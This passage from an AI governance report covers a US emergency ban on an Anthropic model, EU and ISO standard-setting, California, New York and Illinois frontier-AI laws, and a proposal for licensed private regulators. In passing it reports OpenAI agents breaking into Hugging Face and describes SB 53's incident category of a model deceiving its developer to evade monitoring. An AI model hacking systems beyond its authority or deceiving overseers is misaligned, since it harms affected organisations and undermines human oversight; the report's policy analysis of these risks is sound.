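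A ban by nationality is also poorly suited to the reported problem, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. Under the directive's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. As worded, the directive also covered the British staff of UK AISI, who had been testing the model's safeguards. The ban would make more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign spies, but they did not say so publicly.

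Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Defense Department. The timing doesn't prove this, since Anthropic had also just released an unusually capable hacking model. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what would resolve it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

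Commerce lifted the limits on 30 June. Because the original order was unpublished, other developers couldn't use it to work out what Anthropic had needed to change, or how to avoid a similar order. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software lost the model after three days and couldn't predict when it would return.

### Trusted partners without published criteria

Under Executive Order 14409, the government also helps developers choose the "trusted partners" who receive a covered frontier model before the public does. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

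A place on this list offers the same kind of head start as Project Glasswing, but nobody outside the process knows how to qualify. Liu points out in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the order contains no criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation should be eligible.

In this respect, the government is now less open than Anthropic, which has, since October, published what applicants must show to get access to Mythos. A regional power company that Anthropic rejects can at least compare its application with those requirements. If officials pass over such a company, it can't tell whether they doubted its security, preferred a larger firm or had never heard of it. The public also can't tell whether officials favoured a company with political connections.

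Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, publish the criteria after consulting the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be "function-based", which could mean asking how many people depend on an organisation's systems, whether it can repair flaws quickly and how well it would protect the model. A small company that maintains widely used software might then rank above a famous bank.

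Publishing the criteria could show spies which kinds of company to infiltrate and dishonest applicants what to claim. But an intelligence service can already guess that power companies and large software firms are likely partners, and officials could keep the list of members secret and verify applicants' claims. The NSA's benchmark could also stay classified, because an organisation can show that it runs a water system without knowing how well a model hacks.

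NIST would do more to make the process open than to make it independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and the secretary of commerce could put pressure on it. Published criteria would still make favouritism easier to spot. They would be more useful if officials also had to report each year how many organisations of each type applied and how many succeeded.

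The June directive may make developers less willing to take part in the order's voluntary review, because a company that submits an unfinished model could be giving officials the evidence for a later ban. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider how actions like the Anthropic suspension affect companies' willingness to comply. A written promise about how officials may use what they learn would reduce this worry, but would also limit their ability to act on a real danger.

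### What national security can justify keeping secret

A government has good reasons to act quickly and say little. Describing a jailbreak in public would help people use it, and explaining how officials learned of it might expose a source. If a hostile government is already using a model to attack power stations, a month of hearings would be far too slow. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

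These reasons justify less secrecy than the government used in June. Commerce could have kept the jailbreak secret and still published the law it relied on, the general kind of danger, and the conditions for lifting the order. Other developers would then have known what the government expected of them, and few attackers would have learned anything useful.

The Defense Department case also shows why someone outside the department should check claims of urgency. The department said it had to act before giving Anthropic a chance to respond. Yet it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. A phased removal may have been the only practical option during a war, but it left time to hear from the company first. The memo's main technical claim did not survive five months of litigation in California, and a week of questions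 before the department acted might have exposed its weakness.

Ordinary lawsuits are a poor remedy for a short ban. Lin's temporary order came within weeks of the March designation, but final rulings took almost six months in California and nearly seven in Washington. The June directive lasted 18 days. Export control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic might have struggled to get a hearing at all.

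Emergency bans could follow the rule suggested earlier for delayed releases and last only a short, fixed period unless a judge extended them. The judge could read the classified evidence in private, as American judges already do when they approve surveillance of foreign spies. The judge in those hearings usually hears only from the government, which is a known weakness. To address it, a lawyer with a security clearance could argue the developer's side, and a technical expert from outside the department could test whether the reported danger was real. Officials could still shut off a dangerous model on the day they discovered the problem, but they would have to persuade a judge to keep it off after the fixed period ended.

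## Writing shared standards

Emergency orders deal with one model at a time. When governments want a rule for every developer, they often leave the details to a consensus standard, whose drafters can end up settling questions that legislators avoided. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the risk that remains in a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, to be "acceptable". Legislators didn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and left a committee of mostly company employees, consultants and academics to work out what a provider must do.

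### From proposal to published standard

The best-known standards body is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its members are national standards organisations, one per country, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, have a joint committee that has worked on AI since 2017. A standard usually goes through five steps:

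1. A member proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the committee members who vote must agree, and several must offer an expert to work on it.
2. A working group writes a draft, with one expert as editor.
3. The committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important group. The agreement doesn't have to be unanimous.
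4. National bodies collect public comments and vote within 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO makes any final corrections, holds a second vote if the changes are technical, and publishes the standard.

A shared standard usually takes about three years to write. It needs consensus, which is defined so that an objection counts only while somebody keeps making it. This favours organisations with money, because keeping up an objection can mean paying an expert to attend meetings for years.

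European standards follow a similar path. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. EN 18286 was the first to be finished. Its public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is dated October 2025, and people in Germany could comment on it until 20 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology rules, records that the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. That was almost 41 months after the Commission's request.

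That is quick for Europe. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the average is six years and that the Commission wants to cut it to four. CEN and CENELEC had already taken shortcuts in October 2025, when they let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed AI drafts and allowed publication without a final vote if a draft had passed an earlier vote. This saves months, but national bodies lose their chance to reject a text after seeing how the drafters have changed it.

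### How a voluntary standard gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard just because it has been published, but customers can require suppliers to follow it. A hospital, for example, might buy AI software only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

Courts can also give weight to a standard. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) explains that an American company accused of negligence can cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it took reasonable care. A company that falsely claims to follow a standard may also face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving its customers.

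Standards have their strongest effect through legislation. If the Commission approves a European standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, officials presume that a company following it has met the matching legal requirement. This is called a "presumption of conformity". A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. Most companies will probably choose the standard, so its drafters have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

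EN 18286 gives this protection for only one duty. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, so it covers how a provider organises its work. A provider could follow it carefully and still sell a biased product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly argues in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company can complete every required step for finding and reducing bias, and people may still be harmed. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. Anthropic obtained a certificate for it in January 2025, which is evidence about how the company is managed but little evidence about whether Mythos 5 is safe.

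### Comparing the routes

Companies also develop common rules outside formal standards bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to identify good safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It can work quickly because its few members have similar problems and don't need to persuade anyone else. Its advice isn't binding, but it can influence what regulators accept as the "state of the art".

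In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidance. It asked for ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021, published two drafts for comment, and finished it in January 2023. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has drafted more specific advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Anyone can comment, but officials decide what to write, and their superiors can change it. In July 2025, the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which harms matter, but developers and their customers can't rely on guidance for long if each new president rewrites it.

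The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models. The table separates international and European formal bodies because only European standards carry a presumption of conformity.

| Route | Who is in the room | Who pays | Who can block it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies and the Forum's staff | Member companies | Member companies | Often months; no fixed process |
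| ISO and IEC | Experts chosen by national bodies | Experts' employers; members' fees and sales of standards | National bodies, by vote | About three years |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts chosen by European national bodies; some civil society groups without votes | As above, plus EU grants | National bodies, by vote; the Commission can deny legal effect | 41 months for the first AI Act standard |
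| NIST and CAISI | Officials; anyone can comment | US taxpayers | Officials and the White House | 18 months for the 2023 framework |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, developers, officials, researchers and civil society | The EU; participants cover their own time | The Commission and member states; each company can refuse to sign | Just over nine months |

The two fastest routes for frontier models, the Forum and the EU code, also gave developers the best access to the drafters. Speed may not require such access. NIST consulted the public more than once and still took only half as long as ISO usually does, because it didn't need the commenters to agree.

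### The EU's code of practice

The Commission opened the drafting of the code in September 2024, after almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts before the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reports that developers could attend special workshops with the chairs without other participants present. The group also complained that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

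The industry did not get everything it wanted. The safety chapter calls on signatories to report serious incidents and, in most cases, to have outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. But developers still choose how much risk is acceptable, so the chairs seem to have tightened existing company practice and left the main decision to the companies.

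Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to show regulators in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing gives a company less protection than following a formal standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only those standards provide a presumption of conformity. The Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models. If it asked in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first one would have legal effect in about June 2030.

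### Who takes part in JTC 21

Outsiders have trouble finding out who writes Europe's AI standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct discourages participants from revealing who else attends or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

- 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, a combined 55%
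- 23 came from universities and think tanks, or 16%
- 13 came from civil society, or 9%.

The companies included Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, with four current employees each. The group couldn't confirm every membership, and people who want to advertise their expertise may be more likely to mention the committee online. The Commission put the true total at more than 200.

The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. A few months earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The questionnaire's results are on a private platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or whether self-employed consultants called themselves independent.

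The two counts may be closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory's three groups leave 29 of the 143 members unclassified. If none of the 29 represented industry, 65 members, or 45%, came from outside industry. The dispute would then be about whether industry has slightly more or slightly less than half of the members.

Membership also doesn't show how much influence a company has. National delegations cast the votes, and Euronews (2025) reports that companies make up 56% of the national AI committee in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. A multinational can join the committee in each country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support the same position, then realised they all had the same boss. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's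 leader has to present the position its members agreed on.

Even fewer people do the work. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people followed it closely and at most five wrote the text. A civil society group with one capable drafter could therefore have more influence than its 9% share suggests. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC says it contributed to the standard from the beginning.

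But capable drafters cost money. The EU gives four groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects, including AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000, roughly the salary Anthropic has advertised for one entry-level job. The groups can argue for changes to standards but can't vote on them.

In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had earlier objected that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers would exclude AI companies and their expertise from JTC 21. Their expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding their names. Participants could declare their employers and paying clients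 without giving up their seats.

The EU could also balance the leadership. In November, its AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). However, the Forum only advises, so its members have less at stake.

### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard with legal effect. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators cited the late standards, along with slow preparations by national governments, as reasons to amend the Act. They moved two deadlines:

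- For high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their earlier dates. A private committee can thus help delay a public law without anyone voting against it, and some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies wanted this. The group's best example is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that American companies pushed Europe to adopt. The argument held up work on quality management for more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to organisations, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

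The dispute doesn't prove that anyone wanted a delay. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has an obvious reason to prefer one standard worldwide. In February 2025, the Commission also found problems with the drafts' technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Such problems could arise in any committee attempting something new.

Companies that dislike a law shouldn't gain from a late standard, whatever caused the delay. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver adequate standards, but in February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning to. In October, it proposed clearer deadlines and clearer rules for using this fallback. A fixed date after which officials would write the specifications themselves would give everyone on the committee a reason to finish.

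### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that private consensus standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They accept that such standards have faults, but say no institution can be highly expert, democratic, quick and cheap at once, so critics should compare standards with real governments, which also have limitations.

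Mueller and Yoo mainly argue that companies can choose between competing standards and abandon bad ones. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect home computers to networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other developers of the web became frustrated with slow discussions at one organisation and founded another. If a government makes one technical design compulsory, companies can't try alternatives and may have to keep using the design after it is out of date. Governments could set a target and let companies decide how to meet it, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that regulators can measure AI risks well enough.

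The comparison with Wi-Fi works less well for safety standards. Someone with a slow connection notices and buys something else, but much of the harm from a weak safety standard may fall on people who never bought the product, while the developer that chose it saves money. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some standards, such as those against discrimination, may bring a company no quick benefit. They expect three pressures to make companies adopt these standards anyway.

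The first is the threat of government regulation. However, they also recommend private standards because these require less of government at a time of hostility to federal agencies. That same hostility makes the threat of regulation less believable. The US government did intervene against Fable 5, but its unpublished order gave developers no standard to follow.

The second is the existing law on negligence and discrimination. It gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms but, like OpenAI's plan for CAISI, is weak protection against a catastrophe.

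The third is public anger. Mueller and Yoo imagine companies leaving for a more lenient standards body while academics and civil society stay behind and write a stricter standard, which would make the companies look bad for choosing the weaker one. This could work, but it would take people to write the stricter standard, and the groups at JTC 21 already struggle to pay for enough experts.

Some critics object to what standards committees decide as well as who sits on them. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts that standards are useful for technical details, but she doesn't think private organisations should decide questions of fundamental rights. For example, a committee can choose a reliable way to measure whether hiring software rejects more women than men, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political question, even if the answer is a number.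 Mueller and Yoo reply that a well-designed committee can be a good place to negotiate such values, but whether it is depends on who can afford to attend.

The public may also have to pay to read a standard. DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, although it generally lets people read drafts free online while they are open for comment. In 2024, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only after it has cited that standard in the Official Journal. It says releasing earlier drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. People may therefore be able to read a rule without learning who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

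Consensus standards seem most useful for the less political items on Mueller and Yoo's list, such as test methods, reports of flaws and the information a developer should publish about a model. Companies know a lot about these subjects, and a shared format helps everyone. For example, a committee could specify how many attempts a model gets at a simulated network attack, but a public body should decide how many successes are acceptable.

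### Where company frameworks and standards conflict

Developers' safety frameworks and formal risk standards often prescribe different ways to manage the same danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000 for general risk management and ISO/IEC 23894 for AI.

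The most important difference between medical device safety standards and AI developers' frameworks is what happens after a test. A device manufacturer following such a standard estimates how likely a failure is to hurt patients and how badly, then compares the result with criteria it has already set. AI developers often skip this step when they use capability thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues found that their frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is.

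The frameworks also start with a list of dangers, while the standards call for a systematic search that could reveal new ones. The standards make top management accountable for risk and have a separate body oversee it. The frameworks divide these jobs in different ways, and most don't clearly promise enough staff and money to do them.

In other respects, the companies are ahead. Several of their frameworks provide for outside testing and for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards rarely cover. Company frameworks also change much faster. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic revised its policy roughly monthly between February and July. A five-year-old test would be useless for a frontier model, but outsiders can hardly hold a company to a rule that changes every month.

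The memo recommends combining the two, but the standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include an organisation's profits. ISO's guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A frontier AI standard should use the second definition, because under the first a developer could treat a delayed product launch and a cyberattack on a hospital as two risks to balance against each other. The drafters could put the definition, the duties of managers and the method for judging risk in a stable main text, and the tests in an annex that they update every few months.

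### Standards across borders

Governments have begun to compare their methods for testing AI. In 2024, the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members have run joint tests, for example of how models behave in different languages. In December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can help members measure danger in the same way, but it can't make a developer do anything, and China isn't a member.

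The United Nations includes almost every country but has even less control over developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence and isn't supposed to prescribe policy. The dialogue gives countries without a frontier developer a place to raise objections. The United States, which has the leading developers, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it may well ignore the panel's reports.

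*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants countries to coordinate around a standards body that could control the slowing or pausing of releases. Anthropic has also suggested a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. The main bodies that Google and OpenAI propose are American, and Meta's plan doesn't address international cooperation. Uuk reports that officials in Brussels were considering a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections in November.

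A global body would need a way to deal with countries that ignored its standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum rules for aircraft and airports, but a country can announce that it will do something different. If AI standards allowed this, countries with weaker rules could attract developers. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries.

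This would put real pressure on a small country that hosted a careless developer. It would work less well against the United States or China, because few governments could do without either country's AI. Both would probably have to agree to the standards before anyone could enforce them, which would give each a lot of influence over the drafting. Other countries could still insist on published drafts and a vote on how much danger developers may impose on people abroad.

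## Public law built on privately written rules

Without waiting for a standards committee, a legislature can make each company write its own safety rules and punish it for breaking them, as California, New York and Illinois have chosen to do. It can also license private regulators to write the rules and let developers choose among them. In both designs, private organisations write most of the rules and the state enforces them.

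### What California requires

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the bill's provision on a "kill switch" for shutting a model down completely as one of its most controversial. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safety practices and the state would check their claims. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which put a version of this approach into law from 1 January 2026.

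AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Some duties apply to any developer that has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, or started to. Most apply only to "large" ones, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally
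- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a reason
- publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks.

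Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term is defined narrowly, so stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is the only category that requires no harm, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

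The law also bars developers from punishing employees who warn the attorney general, federal officials or their own managers about a catastrophic danger, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a company can do something very dangerous without breaking SB 53.

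Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. They apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

SB 53 doesn't let state officials approve, test or block a model, tell a developer that its threshold is too high, or add safety requirements. The "verify" half of the approach is therefore fairly weak. The state receives summaries, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the redacted material for five years, so the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

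It may also cover fewer models than its supporters expected. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter before it was amended in March 2026. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", required annual outside audits, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators would amend it. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendments removed the release ban, the audits and the whistleblower section, and cut the penalties by 90%.

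California legislators similarly added outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed them before passing the bill. CSIS concludes that such provisions are vulnerable to industry opposition, and that the state bills that became law mostly mirror what companies already do.

Illinois kept the audits in the AI safety act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

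| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection written for AI | Yes, for some staff | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

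In New York, unlike in California, a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to carry out the act, including further reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature. A large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the requirement is somewhat like a licence, it doesn't test whether the model is safe.

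Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers can't easily avoid them. The laws are similar enough that a company can write one framework for all three, which saves a lot of duplicated work. But because the laws are so similar, any mistake in California's definitions is repeated in the other two states.

### Anthropic's two documents

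Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The document covers hacking, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sets tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework, as a voluntary document that describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The two can differ considerably. For example, the compliance framework covers hacking, but the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, sets no threshold for it.

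A company has a good reason to divide its promises this way. It can be fined for breaking a promise in the compliance framework, so it will want to word that document cautiously and put its more ambitious ideas elsewhere. SB 53 still covers the voluntary policy to some extent, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But Anthropic can drop a commitment from that policy without having to justify the change to California.

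Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, in its view, the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition gets tougher. The law still lets a developer weaken even its compliance framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

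### The first year of enforcement

In the best-documented decision under SB 53 so far, the state said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The outcome isn't surprising given the law's definitions, since nobody was physically hurt. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't help with an incident that doesn't have to be reported. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill.

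At least one company has been publicly accused of breaking SB 53. A watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had done so in the dispute over its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI said it was complying. The attorney general does not appear to have fined anyone under the law. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. That sounds more like an ordinary negligence claim than a complaint about a framework or a missing report.

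The Carnegie Endowment's November study, by Singer and colleagues, treats the law as an experiment that has barely started. It says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. It also says the state needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. The Hugging Face case suggests that incident reporting is the most urgent of these, because officials can't review incidents that aren't reported to them.

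### Keeping a weak promise

Suppose one developer promises to run ten safety tests on every model and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. Only the first has broken SB 53, although its model is probably better tested, so a law like this can lead careful companies to promise less.

The Illinois audits would not fix this. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The audits should catch a developer that ignores its framework, which is worth doing, but a developer with a vague framework will probably find it easy to pass.

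*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress should require companies to have reasonable safeguards, as in the original RAISE Act, and let agencies turn good industry practice into minimum standards. A court could then find a company at fault for promising too little. Four months later, New York deleted the release ban that the group had presented as a model.

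Supporters of the lighter laws reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues also argue that disclosure will produce the evidence later laws need. Once several developers have published their thresholds and test results, a legislature can compare them and make the best practice compulsory.

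This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it holds only if the evidence reaches the people who write the later rules. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The most informative incident of the year became public through other routes.

California legislators introduced several bills on frontier AI on 7 December, the first day of their new session. One would place independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports AB 1, which he says would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He also endorses the much more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that developers can spend on AI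 research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. SB 27 could also lead to speed limits that the government adjusts over time.

If SB 27 passed, California would stop relying on rules that companies write for themselves. The bills are some evidence that a weak first law can lead to a stronger one, but a famous break-in seems to have prompted SB 27 much more than SB 53's disclosures did.

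### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress has not overridden any of these laws. In 2025, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those with burdensome AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

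The federal government has challenged a state AI law in court once, in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, and the litigation over what remains has continued. That case concerns equal treatment, so a ruling would reveal little about whether SB 53 is constitutional.

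The most developed proposal in Congress is a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Six months later, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If it became law in June 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until June 2030, two and a half years later than planned.

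Developers would save money with a single national rule, and a state has no special claim to decide how much risk the whole country should accept. But overriding state laws is fair only if the federal law is at least as protective. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law meets or exceeds the company's own proposal, while OpenAI describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard. California's SB 53 already states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

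### Ball's market for private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different way to divide the work. Private regulators would write the safety standards, and the government would regulate the regulators. It would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators with technical credibility and independence from industry.
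2. Each regulator publishes standards. A developer can choose a regulator, or stay out of the system altogether.
3. The regulator certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them every year.
4. A certified developer can't be sued in tort, the law of wrongful injury, for harm that results when other people misuse its models.
5. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdraws its certificate.
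6. The commission periodically reviews the regulators. If one has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company, because nobody could run a network while paying for all the harm its customers did with it. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, one unpredictable case at a time. His proposal covers whole companies rather than individual models because developers now update models almost weekly.

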